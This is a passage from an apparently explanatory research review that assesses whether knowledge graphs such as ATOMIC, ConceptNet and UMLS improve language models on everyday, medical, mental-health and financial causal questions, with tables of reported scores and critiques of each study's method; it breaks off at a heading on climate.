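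Plain word search ranked a correct item first for 45.3% of the product questions, 25.9% of the questions about papers and 12.7% of the biomedical questions. CARA, an agent that explores the graph and uses causal scoring, reached 62.4%, 84.9% and 59.5%. Most of that gain comes from the exploration, since ARK, a similar agent without the causal scoring, reached 59.0%, 80.1% and 58.6%.

The difference in the final answers is smaller still. Liu and colleagues scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Averaged over the three graphs, the model scored 17.4 without retrieval, 36.6 with ARK and 37.4 with CARA. The causal scoring may have other benefits, because CARA's answers stuck more closely to the evidence than ARK's, but it also made the system slower. CARA took an average of 276 seconds to answer a biomedical question, while ARK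 took 141.

Like ATOMIC, these graphs are fixed, yet they greatly helped a recent model with 27 billion parameters. A graph can evidently still be useful if it holds details that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the features of particular products. ATOMIC's facts are useful to people because nearly everyone knows them, so they are unlikely to help a model in this way.

### Whether a model uses the graph it is given

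A correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the graph or its own memory. Poorly chosen facts can also make a model's answers worse. Yuan and colleagues tested a small model on a Chinese pharmacists' exam. A graph covering only part of the required knowledge lowered the model's score with five of six lookup methods, while a graph made for the exam raised it with all six.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separate the graph's influence from that of the model's memory in *GRACE* by asking each question with five versions of the same graph. Their 4,028 questions come from Wikidata and concern general facts, such as which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris, rather than causes and effects.

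- The intact graph links Paris to France and France to the euro.
- The broken graph lacks one of the necessary links, so the right response is that there is not enough information.
- One graph adds a tempting wrong answer, such as the French franc as a former currency.
- One graph adds heavily connected but irrelevant items, such as Europe and the EU.
- The swapped graph replaces the euro with the franc, and the model should answer "franc".

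Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, chose the expected answer for 60.9% of questions with the intact graph. The two kinds of distraction lowered this by less than two points, but with the swapped graph it gave the expected answer only 42.4% of the time. The model often fails to follow a graph that contradicts what it has learned, so editing a graph is an unreliable way to correct a model's outdated information.

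With the broken graph, Qwen3.5 answered that it lacked information in 54.6% of cases and usually gave some other answer in the rest. Pham and colleagues count those other answers as errors, although "euro" would still be true. When the model fills a gap from memory, a user who only wants the right answer loses nothing, but the answer can no longer be traced to its source.

Pham and colleagues then trained a small network to highlight the facts that looked most relevant for the model. In a separate set of runs, this raised accuracy with the intact graph from 62.8% to 69.0% but lowered it with the broken graph from 55.4% to 47.4%. The facts left in the broken graph were still relevant, and highlighting them made the model more likely to answer when the evidence was incomplete. Adding a check on whether the whole graph was sufficient raised the broken-graph score to 67.9%, but it also made the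 model refuse some questions it could have answered. Nearly all the broken graphs contained the label "Unknown entity", so the network may have learned to detect that label.

The most direct evidence on whether models need a graph comes from a test in which a program decided, from the question alone, whether to look anything up. The stricter version skipped the graph for 68% of questions. With the intact graph, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 60.9% to 59.5%, so for most of these questions the model's memory was about as good as the graph. With the swapped graph, it fell by 9.7 points, because that graph contained information the model could not have known. Facts about falling, pain and needing money rarely change, but prices, suppliers and recent events often do.

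## Whether gains on everyday questions carry over to specialised ones

A model that gets better at COPA's everyday questions may not get better at questions about infections or interest rates. Whether to expect improvement there depends on what training on a graph teaches. If causal reasoning is a single skill, practice on everyday causes and effects should help in any field. Someone who can work out that shutting factories would not make the air worse could use the same steps to work out that stopping a drug would not make its side effects worse. But if a graph helps only by supplying facts, it can help only when it contains the facts a question needs. For example, ATOMIC records that someone who calls the police may start to panic, but that fact would not help a model judge whether pneumonia leads to sepsis.

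The two expectations differ most for questions the graph doesn't cover. Scores on these should also rise if training teaches a general skill, but if it only supplies facts the model lacked, they should stay the same, or fall if the training damages other abilities. CausalBERT's gains on risk and security pairs look like evidence of a general skill, since its training pairs came from general sources, but the methods it beat were weak.

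### Matching the graph to the questions

In *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (2019), Ma, Francis and colleagues compared ConceptNet and ATOMIC on two tests, CommonsenseQA and DREAM. DREAM has 10,197 questions about dialogues from English-language exams, and many are about what a speaker thinks or feels.

They used each graph with a BERT model in two ways. The first, attention-based injection, looks up facts for a question and feeds them into the model as it answers. The second continues the model's pre-training on text from the graph. For ConceptNet, this text was about 930,000 sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, the collection ConceptNet is based on, because sentences made from ConceptNet's triples had given little benefit. All scores are averages over three runs.

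| Use of the graph | CommonsenseQA | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| ConceptNet facts injected | 67.3% | 69.6% |
| ATOMIC facts injected | not reported | 70.1% |
| trained on Open Mind sentences | 65.2% | 62.6% |
| trained on ATOMIC | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| trained on Open Mind sentences, ConceptNet facts injected | 69.0% | not reported |

Adding ConceptNet facts improved results on CommonsenseQA by 3.2 points according to the reported scores, though Ma and colleagues give the gain as 2.8 points in their text. The same method did not improve scores on DREAM, which has no connection with ConceptNet.

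CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet and so favours that graph, but even here not every matching triple helps. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. ConceptNet has a triple placing revolving doors at each of the five options, including New York, so those triples can't distinguish between them. The useful triple links "bank" to "security".

Ma and colleagues then sorted the CommonsenseQA questions by the ConceptNet relation that links the question to its right answer.

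| Relation | Questions | No graph | ConceptNet facts injected | Trained on ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 194 | 66.5% | 70.6% | 66.0% |
| CausesDesire | 28 | 57.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% |
| Desires | 27 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 74.1% |
| HasPrerequisite | 46 | 69.6% | 73.9% | 63.0% |
| HasSubevent | 39 | 64.1% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| CapableOf | 109 | 65.1% | 66.1% | 60.6% |
| Antonym | 92 | 55.4% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
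| AtLocation | 596 | 64.9% | 67.4% | 62.8% |

Training on ATOMIC helped with the two relations about desires, made almost no difference to Causes, and lowered the scores for all the others. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how well the graph matches the questions, since ATOMIC contains a lot about what people want and how events affect them, but little about where things are.

The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the gains on the two desire relations total only three questions. ATOMIC should also have suited the HasPrerequisite questions, since its xNeed relation records what a person has to do first, but the model got three more of those wrong. On the Causes questions, which are the most relevant here, ATOMIC training changed the number of right answers from 129 to 128, while ConceptNet facts raised it to 137.

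DREAM gives somewhat better evidence that the match between graph and question matters. About 500 of its test questions are labelled by the kind of reasoning they require. Injecting ATOMIC facts raised the number of right answers from 126 to 136 on the 196 questions that need commonsense, but barely changed the number on the others. In one dialogue, a woman says that her sixty-mile drive to work doesn't seem that far because the road is not bad. COMET, the model trained to write new ATOMIC entries, predicted that she was happy. It also linked the right answer (she doesn't mind the drive) to being calm and the wrong ones to being annoyed or frustrated.

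*Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (Oltramari, Francis and colleagues, 2022) reviews these results together with the later zero-shot experiments. In those experiments, models were trained on questions from ATOMIC or on questions from ConceptNet and other general resources, and each set worked better on the test built from the same graph. Training on both sets gave higher scores than either set alone, or scores within half a point of the better one, on all five tests. A wider graph therefore seems to lower scores only slightly, if at all, even if much of it is irrelevant to a given test.

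Some of the zero-shot gain, however, did not depend on a match between the graph and the test. ATOMIC has no relations for the uses or properties of objects, yet questions made from it helped on PhysicalIQA, the test about handling objects, as much as the general resources did. The models may have carried over causal reasoning, or they may only have benefited from practice at choosing between answers.

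A graph can also cover the right topic in too little detail. Oltramari and colleagues give the example of a question about whether to wear a shawl on or under the shoulders. A ConceptNet triple that locates shawls at shoulders fits both answers. Specialised questions often depend on such details, for example the dose of a drug.

### Why training shifts a model more than injected facts do

Attention-based injection leaves the model a way to disregard facts that don't help. Ma and colleagues turn each fact into a short phrase, such as "book at location library", and then into a vector. For each word in the question, the network scores how well every fact fits and mixes the facts according to those scores:

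*a* = Σ *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector of fact *j*, *s*ⱼ is its score, and *w*ⱼ is its share of the mixture *a*. If two facts score 2 and 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The shares add up to 1, so this step cannot exclude every fact. But the next layer receives both the mixture and the word's original vector, and can learn to rely mainly on the original.

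Continued pre-training offers no such choice, because it changes the weights that process every later question. Ma and colleagues hid words only in the second item of each ATOMIC triple, so each correction trained BERT to predict phrases like "to get to work". This training did not reward BERT for keeping its other abilities, such as finding a statement in a long dialogue.

On DREAM's simplest questions, whose answers are more or less stated in the dialogue, BERT answered 48 of 54 correctly without a graph and 36 after training on ATOMIC. These questions need no outside knowledge, so a lack of relevant facts in ATOMIC can't explain the drop, and forgetting is a better explanation.

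Ma and colleagues believe that the training shifts a model towards the graph's own subject matter, so accuracy falls less on commonsense questions than on others. The ATOMIC results fit this explanation, as accuracy fell by 8 points on questions labelled as needing commonsense and by 13 points on the rest. But after training on Open Mind sentences, it fell by 9 points on the commonsense questions and 8 on the rest, so some of the loss seems to occur whatever the type of question.

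Training a model on a commonsense graph does not have to lower its scores. Hosseini and colleagues found that COPA scores rose after training on ATOMIC 2020, perhaps because they wrote the triples as ordinary sentences and COPA's questions are also short sentences about everyday events. Medical notes and financial reports look much less like ATOMIC than COPA does, so for them, training on an everyday graph is riskier than injecting its facts.

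### OSCR: one graph for everyday and health questions

The most direct test of carry-over used ConceptNet to train a model and then tried it on both everyday and health questions. In *Enhancing Question Answering by Injecting Ontological Knowledge through Regularization*, Goodwin and Demner-Fushman (2020) describe a method called OSCR, for Ontology-based Semantic Composition Regularization. It adds a penalty to BERT's usual pre-training on Wikipedia, in three steps:

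1. A program finds every phrase in a sentence that has an entry in ConceptNet. In a sentence about British policy during the Spanish Civil War, it finds "British", "policy" and "Spanish Civil War", as well as shorter phrases such as "Civil War".
2. A small network combines the vectors of the words in each phrase into one vector for the whole phrase. The simplest version adds them up and applies a linear layer.
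3. The program measures how far this composed vector is from a ready-made ConceptNet vector for the same phrase. It adds the average distance to the training loss.

The penalty is

R = (1/M) · Σ f(W*c*ᵢ + *b*, *e*ᵢ), summed over the M phrases in the sentence

where *c*ᵢ is the composed vector of phrase *i*, *e*ᵢ is its ConceptNet vector, and *f* is a measure of distance. W and *b* are learned numbers that convert BERT's vectors to the same form as ConceptNet's. Suppose "Spanish Civil War" comes out at (0.2, 0.5) after this conversion, and its ConceptNet vector is (0.5, 0.1). The straight-line distance is 0.5. If the only other phrase is 0.1 away from its target, the penalty is 0.3. Training lowers it by making BERT represent phrases more as ConceptNet does.

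OSCR's penalty can teach BERT which things belong together, but not which event is the cause. The ConceptNet vectors place related items close together, so "smoking" and "cancer" may be neighbours, but the distance between them is the same in both directions. The vectors also don't record whether two items are close because one causes the other or because they are related in some other way. They aren't based on ConceptNet alone, but also on word vectors learned from ordinary text and film subtitles.

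Goodwin and Demner-Fushman tested the model on COPA, the Story Cloze Test and a health test called Recognizing Question Entailment. In the Story Cloze Test, the model chooses the right ending for a four-sentence story. The health test pairs a question from the public with one from a list of frequently asked questions, and the model decides whether an answer to the listed question would also answer the person's question. For example, if someone asks whether sepsis can be prevented and whether people can get it from a hospital, "Who gets sepsis?" counts as a match, but "What is the economic cost of sepsis?" does not.

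| Way of combining words | COPA | Story Cloze | Health questions | Health pairs right (of 302) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untreated model | 55.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 226 |
| best way for each test | 73.6% | 88.0% | 77.8% | 235 |
| way that was best for COPA | 73.6% | 88.0% | 75.5% | 228 |
| way that was best for health | 60.6% | 85.9% | 77.8% | 235 |
| simplest way | 72.8% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 231 |

The gains are 18.4 points on COPA, 13.8 on Story Cloze and 3.0 on the health questions. The health gain amounts to nine pairs. If the two models disagreed on 15% of the pairs, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. The gain also comes from the setting that did best on the health questions, out of several tried. With the setting that did best on COPA, the model got only two more health pairs right than the model without this training.

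Goodwin and Demner-Fushman suggest that medical language needs a more complex way of combining words, because the most complex of their three methods did best on the health questions. It beat the simplest method by four pairs.

The health task is to match questions, and a model can recognise that a question about catching sepsis in hospital resembles "Who gets sepsis?" without knowing what causes sepsis. The small gain therefore doesn't show that causal reasoning fails to carry over, and even a large gain would have been little evidence that it does. The health test also had 8,588 training pairs, compared with COPA's 500 training questions, so the graph had less to add. ConceptNet was the only graph in the experiment, so the result doesn't show how a medical graph would have performed.

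The COPA gain itself is doubtful. Without OSCR, the model that Goodwin and Demner-Fushman pre-trained themselves scored only 55.2%, about 19 points below ordinary BERT-base in other researchers' experiments. OSCR raised this weak model to about the level that BERT reaches without a graph. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Goodwin and Demner-Fushman, 2019), gives 88.6% as the best published score on Story Cloze, so OSCR's result there is at least close to the best of its time.

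OSCR avoided the damage that Ma and colleagues saw. On SQuAD, a test whose answers mostly appear in the accompanying passage, the model scored 86.6% without ConceptNet and 86.5% with it. This is probably because BERT continued to predict hidden words in Wikipedia during training, which kept its other abilities in use.

### Transfer from one causal test to another

If causal reasoning is one skill, practice on one causal test should improve scores on others, even without a graph. For CALM-Bench, Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned models on one test and then on another, and compared their scores with those of models fine-tuned only on the second. COPA covers everyday events, aNLI and CosmosQA also cover social situations, and e-CARE includes some science. WIQA and ROPES are mainly about science. In ROPES, the model reads a background passage and applies it to a new situation, such as deciding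 which of two imaginary planets has more pollutants in its atmosphere.

They used BERT-base and ERNIE 2.0, a model of the same size whose pre-training included tasks meant to teach it facts. (This ERNIE is unrelated to the one trained on Wikidata.) Each cell of the table gives the result for BERT first, then the result for ERNIE 2.0. The top row gives scores, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

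| Trained first on | aNLI | COPA | CosmosQA | e-CARE | WIQA | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 61%, 64% | 64%, 71% | 57%, 63% | 76%, 76% | 65%, 64% | 58%, 53% |
| aNLI | – | +11, +7 | +4, 0 | 0, +2 | −1, +1 | +1, +8 |
| COPA | +2, 0 | – | +4, −1 | −4, +1 | 0, +2 | −6, −3 |
| CosmosQA | +1, +2 | +5, +1 | – | 0, 0 | −1, +2 | +2, −12 |
| e-CARE | +2, 0 | +13, +8 | −2, +2 | – | −2, +2 | −5, +11 |
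| WIQA | 0, 0 | 0, +1 | +3, 0 | −2, −1 | – | −5, +3 |
| ROPES | +2, +2 | +7, −6 | +3, −1 | −4, +1 | −2, +2 | – |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning and knowledge can transfer between tests. But most of the large gains are on COPA, which had 800 training questions in this experiment, while every other test had more than 10,000. Training on e-CARE, whose questions have almost the same format, helped most on COPA. BERT's starting score of 64% on COPA is also about ten points below the usual figure, so much of its gain may come from correcting poor fine-tuning.

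Training on everyday questions barely changed average scores on science questions. Training first on aNLI, COPA or CosmosQA lowered scores on WIQA and ROPES by an average of 0.8 points for BERT and 0.3 for ERNIE 2.0. The changes ranged from −1 to +2 points on WIQA, but from −12 to +8 on ROPES, which suggests that fine-tuning on ROPES was unstable and that its individual results are unreliable.

ERNIE 2.0's score fell less often than BERT's, and Dalal and colleagues credit the factual knowledge from its pre-training. That explanation would support the use of knowledge graphs, but ERNIE 2.0 was also trained on additional text, including Reddit posts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the factual knowledge from that of the additional text.

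Training on several tests at once worked better. Dalal and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of aNLI, CosmosQA, e-CARE and WIQA, then fine-tuned it briefly on the test in question. WIQA scores rose from 65% to 72% for BERT and from 64% to 77% for ERNIE 2.0, but both models had been trained on WIQA's own questions twice. The gains of 3 and 5 points on ROPES are more informative because ROPES was not in the mixture. However, the mixture did contain science questions, so these gains do not clearly show that training on everyday questions helps with science. BERT's score on e-CARE fell by 4 points, even though it had been trained on that test.

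### Newer tests of transfer

*On the Transferability of Causal Knowledge for Language Models* (Dey and Lal, 2025) tested transfer between news and cooking. Models had to judge whether one event in a news story was a precondition for another, and whether one step in a recipe had to come before another. T5-base, a fairly small model, had an F1 of 80% on the recipes after training on recipes alone. Training on news first raised this to 82%, and training on a mixture of news and recipes raised it to 87%.

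The larger T5 did not benefit from the news data. Its F1 on recipes was 92% without the news, 89% with the news first and 91% with the mixture. Dey and Lal suggest that larger models already have this knowledge from pre-training. Size may not be the whole explanation, because FLAN-T5-base scored 91% without any news. It is as small as T5-base but has been trained to follow instructions across general language tasks. That general training helped the small model more than causal training on news did.

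Better evidence for a transferable skill comes from artificial problems. *CauSim*, by Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), uses small computer programs, each a set of rules that calculate some quantities from others. GPT-5 wrote each program by adding one quantity at a time, up to ten, and gave the quantities meaningless four-letter names. A model reads the program and works out what would happen, or would have happened, if someone changed one quantity. Running the program gives the right answer. Astorga and colleagues had a model with 3 billion parameters attempt many of these questions and trained it on its own correct solutions. They then tested it on new programs, some with meaningless names and some about medicine.

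| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on meaningless names | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training on these programs raised the model's score by 24 points on similar programs and by 13 points on the medical ones. This training included no medical content, so new facts cannot explain the medical gain. Some of it may come from practice at reading code and giving answers in the required form, because the medical programs had the same format. But the gain persisted when Astorga and colleagues described the medical systems in ordinary language, and it was largest for a model trained on both code and ordinary-language descriptions.

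*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) reports a similar effect. Training on symbolic examples of causal rules doubled a model's F1 score to about 37% on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations.

These results support the idea of a general skill, but they don't show that a model can learn it from ATOMIC or CauseNet. In CauSim, the question comes with every rule the model needs, and the model trains by working through those rules. Training on a graph usually presents one link at a time and seldom requires the model to work anything out. Real medical questions also leave out most of the rules, so even a model that reasons well still needs facts such as that pneumonia can lead to sepsis.

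No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on ATOMIC or CauseNet and then tested it on causal questions in a specialised field. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) comes close by testing one system, KnowGPT, on both everyday and medical questions. But KnowGPT uses ConceptNet for the everyday questions and a biomedical graph for the medical ones, so its results can't show whether an everyday graph would have helped with the medical questions.

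## Whether graphs built for a specialised field do better

ConceptNet, a general graph, helped OSCR only slightly on health questions. A medical graph might do better on medical questions, and a financial graph on financial ones. The best test would give one model the same specialised questions with no graph, with a general graph and with a specialised graph. None of the main experiments in medicine, finance or climate does this. Most compare a specialised graph with no graph, so they can show that it helps, but not that it helps more than ATOMIC or ConceptNet would.

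A gain is also weaker evidence that a graph helps if the test questions were built from that same graph, as CommonsenseQA's were from ConceptNet. Many specialised tests cover facts, such as whether doctors use a drug for a disease, rather than causes or effects.

### Medical vectors for small models

BioBERT and SciBERT are versions of BERT that learned from huge collections of scientific papers, which takes a lot of time and hardware. Sengupta, Heaton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Methods in Medical Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, looked for a cheaper method. They used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large collection of medical terms and the links between them:

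1. A program finds the medical terms in a question, such as "HIV-1 infection".
2. It looks up a ready-made vector of 50 numbers for each term, based on UMLS triples.
3. A small network converts this vector into the 768 numbers that BERT uses. It learns to do so by aiming for the average of BERT's own vectors for the pieces of the term. For "cysteine", the pieces are "cy", "stein" and "e".
4. The program inserts the result beside the term or after the question, and fine-tuning proceeds as usual.

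The third step's target is something BERT already contains, so the closer the network gets to that target, the less the graph can add.

Sengupta and colleagues tested this on COVID-QA, where the model finds the answer in a scientific article, and PubMedQA, where it answers a research question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Some of the questions are causal, such as one about the main cause of HIV-1 infection in children, but others ask for definitions or numbers. The questions come from research papers, not UMLS, so the graph has no built-in advantage. The table gives the better result from the two ways of inserting vectors.

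| Added to the question | PubMedQA accuracy, BERT | PubMedQA accuracy, RoBERTa | COVID-QA F1, BERT | COVID-QA F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 51.3% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 52.9% |
| random vectors | 53.7% | 52.6% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| UMLS vectors | 53.9% | 53.7% | 48.3% | 51.8% |
| UMLS vectors and definitions | 53.9% | 52.4% | 48.5% | 52.9% |

On PubMedQA, random vectors gave BERT nearly all of the gain it got from UMLS vectors. The UMLS vectors added only 0.2 points more, or one of the 500 test questions. Missing terms can't explain this small difference, because 2,694 of the 2,782 terms found in the questions had UMLS vectors. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that random vectors help by marking which words are medical terms. Fu and colleagues got a similar result with random facts.

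Training on medical text helped far more on this test. BioBERT scored 65.1% on PubMedQA without a graph, 11 points above the best BERT with UMLS vectors. The graph method takes less computing, but here it was a poor substitute for medical training. About 55% of PubMedQA's answers are "yes", so every score in the table's first two columns is below what a model would get by always answering "yes". On COVID-QA, BERT was only three points behind BioBERT without the vectors, and adding them brought it within two.

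### KnowGPT and medical exams

KnowGPT, from *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, adds facts to GPT-3.5's prompt. Like Blübaum and Heindorf's system, it uses a trained agent that follows links through a graph. KnowGPT's agent moves from items in the question towards items in the answers, and it earns extra reward for short paths and for staying close to the question's subject. Another program learns which combination of search method and wording suits each question.

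The medical graph has 9,958 items and 44,561 links, taken from UMLS and a database of drugs. The medical test, MedQA, uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. KnowGPT uses ConceptNet for CommonsenseQA and for OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no graph | 71.0% | 60.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with KnowGPT | 81.8% | 92.4% | 78.1% |
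| Llama 3 8B, no graph | 72.3% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4, no graph | 78.6% | 91.0% | 76.3% |

A large gain doesn't require a specialised field, since ConceptNet raised the OpenBookQA score by 32 points and the medical graph raised the MedQA score by 29. Specialised graphs do seem to have an advantage when MedQA is compared with CommonsenseQA, which gained only 11 points even though it came from ConceptNet and MedQA did not come from the medical graph. GPT-3.5 gained most on OpenBookQA and MedQA, the two tests where it started lowest.

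It is also unclear how much of the MedQA gain comes from the medical facts themselves. With a simple search that collected everything within two links, GPT-3.5 scored 58.9% when given the facts as bare triples and 69.5% when given them as sentences, so wording alone added more than ten points. A test with irrelevant medical facts would have shown how much of the rest depends on content, but none was run.

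GPT-4 without a graph came within two points of KnowGPT on MedQA, and Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, scored 21 points above GPT-3.5. As with everyday questions, switching to a newer model could give most of the improvement that the graph did. MedQA is only partly a causal test. Inferring a disease from its symptoms takes causal knowledge, but other questions only require recalling a fact.

### Putting causal links first

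Many links in medical graphs show only that two things are associated. Luo, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Causal Graphs Meet Thoughts*, tried to improve medical answers by searching the causal links first. Their graph comes from SemMedDB, a database of statements that software extracted from medical papers.

Their system gives each type of relation a causal strength and sets aside the weak ones. The language model then writes its reasoning as a series of short steps, and the system searches for a causal path between the medical terms in each step and those in the next. If it finds none, it searches the full graph. It merges similar paths and ranks them by a score:

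score = α*c* + β*t* + γ/(1 + *n*)

Here *c* is the share of the question's medical concepts that the path contains, *t* is the share of matching concept types, and *n* is the number of links. The three weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a three-link path with *c* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.6 scores 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.48. Causal strength affects only which paths reach this final scoring step, not their scores. The model then checks its reasoning against the highest-scoring paths, removes contradictions and answers.

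The table shows the share of correct answers on MedQA.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| no graph | 81.5% | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| ordinary graph retrieval | 83.1% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| new system without causal priority or reasoning steps | 87.3% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| full new system | 88.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% |

The published percentages are consistent with a test of 189 questions. If so, GPT-4o answered 13 more questions correctly with the full system than without a graph, but causal priority and the reasoning steps together account for only two of them. They account for seven with GPT-4 and three with GPT-4o mini. The final rereading made a bigger difference for GPT-4o, which got six fewer right without it. This experiment gives little evidence that the graph's causal links helped, though they may have.

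The questions come from exams rather than from SemMedDB, but Luo and colleagues kept only those that matched something in the causal part of the graph, a small fraction of MedQA. The scores therefore don't measure performance on questions the graph doesn't cover. Retrieval can't help with those and may make answers worse, as an incomplete graph did when Yuan and colleagues tested one on a pharmacists' exam.

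A system may be able to prioritise causal information without a graph. *MedCoT-RAG* (2025) ranks ordinary medical documents by how well they explain disease mechanisms and the reasons for treatments, then guides the model from symptoms to causes to a diagnosis. Luo and colleagues don't compare their system with document retrieval, so their results can't show whether a medical graph is worth building.

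### A causal graph for heart treatment

*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most explicitly causal medical test, which is also the one most closely tied to its graph. The graph is small, with 257 claims about cardiovascular care. Each claim has its own entry, which includes the evidence behind it and the patients it applies to. In one chain, lisinopril acts on an enzyme in a hormone system that affects blood pressure, which in turn affects the risk of heart disease.

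A program used the same graph to write 80 patient scenarios and their correct answers. The task in one scenario is to choose which of lisinopril, atenolol and giving up smoking would best lower an adult's blood pressure. GPT-5.4 answered each scenario four times, with a different kind of context each time. Seven of the 320 answers were missing or incomplete.

| Context given to GPT-5.4 | Right treatment | Wrong choices | Unsupported claims |
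|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.8% | 4 of 77 | not measured |
| medical facts and evidence | 87.3% | 10 of 79 | 25.9% |
| causal chains | 80.8% | 15 of 78 | 19.2% |
| both | 88.6% | 9 of 79 | 11.4% |

GPT-5.4, a strong model, scored lower on choosing treatments when it was given context from the graph, but most of the drop comes from the scoring. In one group of scenarios, the evidence is too weak to support a confident choice, and the desired response is to say so. With each kind of graph context, GPT-5.4 recognised this every time but got no credit for its choice of treatment. The published scores imply nine such scenarios per context, which account for all nine errors with the combined context and nine of the ten with medical facts.

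Causal chains alone did cause some real errors. In scenarios where a treatment works through several pathways, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 40% of the time when given only causal chains, compared with 100% when given both kinds of context. In other scenarios it made almost no errors with or without the graph, so the test had little room to show an improvement.

The graph may still make answers easier to check. The model could cite numbered claims, and the share of claims not supported by the graph was lowest with the combined context. But the prompt contained the chain that the scoring program checked for, so a model could do well partly by copying it. Mumtaz and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot and draw no conclusions about clinical use.

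### Mental health: the same evidence helps and harms

In *MHGraphBench*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions built from PrimeKG, a large biomedical graph. They started with 42 psychiatric disorders and kept 4,621 triples about related drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms.

Two of the tasks test short chains by giving the model a link from a drug to a disease and another from that disease to a second one. In the verification task, the model must determine whether the graph also links the drug to the second disease. In the selection task, it chooses from several options based on the same kind of chain. Liu and colleagues ran each task with and without short descriptions from PrimeKG, after removing wording that might reveal the answer. The table shows the six strongest models.

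| Model | Verification: without → with evidence | Selection: without → with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.6% → 71.4% | 64.0% → 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% → 61.1% | 65.6% → 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% → 68.8% | 54.3% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.3% → 59.7% | 59.8% → 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.2% → 60.0% | 60.8% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.5% → 61.3% | 59.0% → 50.1% |

All six models gained on verification, but two lost on selection. Each task has 1,200 questions, so GPT-4.1's drop of 2.5 points could be chance, but Qwen's drop of 9 points is too large for that. Qwen gained almost 11 points on verification from the same kind of evidence, so its loss on selection doesn't mean it can't use medical facts at all.

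The descriptions may have produced some of the verification gains by making the models vary their answers more, rather than by improving their medical knowledge. Four of the models started at almost exactly 50%, which is what a model scores by guessing or by giving the same answer every time.

These questions are about facts, such as whether a drug treats a disease or is unsafe for people who have it, and none requires the model to explain what causes a disorder. The questions and the evidence both come from PrimeKG, so even the gain on verification is probably larger than it would be on independent questions. The correct answer is "no" whenever PrimeKG lacks the link, so a model could lose points for correctly answering "yes" about a treatment that the graph omits.

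### Finance: answers already in the passage

Financial questions about causes often come with a report that contains the answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues collected 6,786 analysts' reports on US companies, dating from late 2020 to mid-2021, for *Towards Fine-grained Causal Reasoning and QA*. Annotators marked 25,193 cause-effect pairs and labelled each link as causing, enabling or preventing. For example, COVID-19 caused a boom in online shopping but prevented people from going to shopping centres. Annotators then turned the pairs into 24,486 questions, mostly asking "why" or "what if".

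The best model, RoBERTa-large, identified the type of relation correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for people. It did worst on enabling relations, where its F1 was 62.6% when the cause came first in the text and 41.5% when the effect did. On the causal questions, its answer exactly matched the marked one 61.8% of the time. Its word-overlap F1 was 84.4%, so many of its wrong answers probably just began or ended in the wrong place.

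Training on specialised examples made a large difference. A RoBERTa-large model trained only on SQuAD, a general reading test, matched the marked answer just 25.3% of the time. But some of the improvement must come from learning how long the answers should be rather than from learning about finance.

The most comparable recent results come from FinCausal 2026, a competition that also uses passages from financial reports and asks for the cause or effect. Gautam, Hamotskyi and Hänig (2026), in *Causal Connections*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on English and Spanish examples. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the fine-tuned model averaged 4.81 in English, tied for the best score. GPT-5.2 got 4.76 without fine-tuning, and even the much older GPT-3.5 got 4.70. The remaining errors were mostly on passages with several possible causes or with one causal statement inside another. These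 scores can't be compared directly with those of Yang and colleagues, who used a different scoring method, but they show that current models do well on this kind of question.

Neither experiment used a graph. A graph of outside facts would add little when the passage contains the answer and the main difficulty is picking out the right words. A graph could be more useful for questions that depend on several documents. *Multi-Document Financial Question Answering using LLMs* (2024) extracts triples from financial documents and gives them to the model alongside text passages. This beat plain document retrieval on all nine measures but beat retrieval with labelled passages on only four, so much of the benefit may come from the labels, which the graph version also used. Triples are short, so many fit in a prompt, but extracting them adds a step that plain retrieval doesn't need. These triples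 come from the documents being asked about and are mainly used to find scattered facts, not causes in particular.

### Climate: what one triple cannot hold

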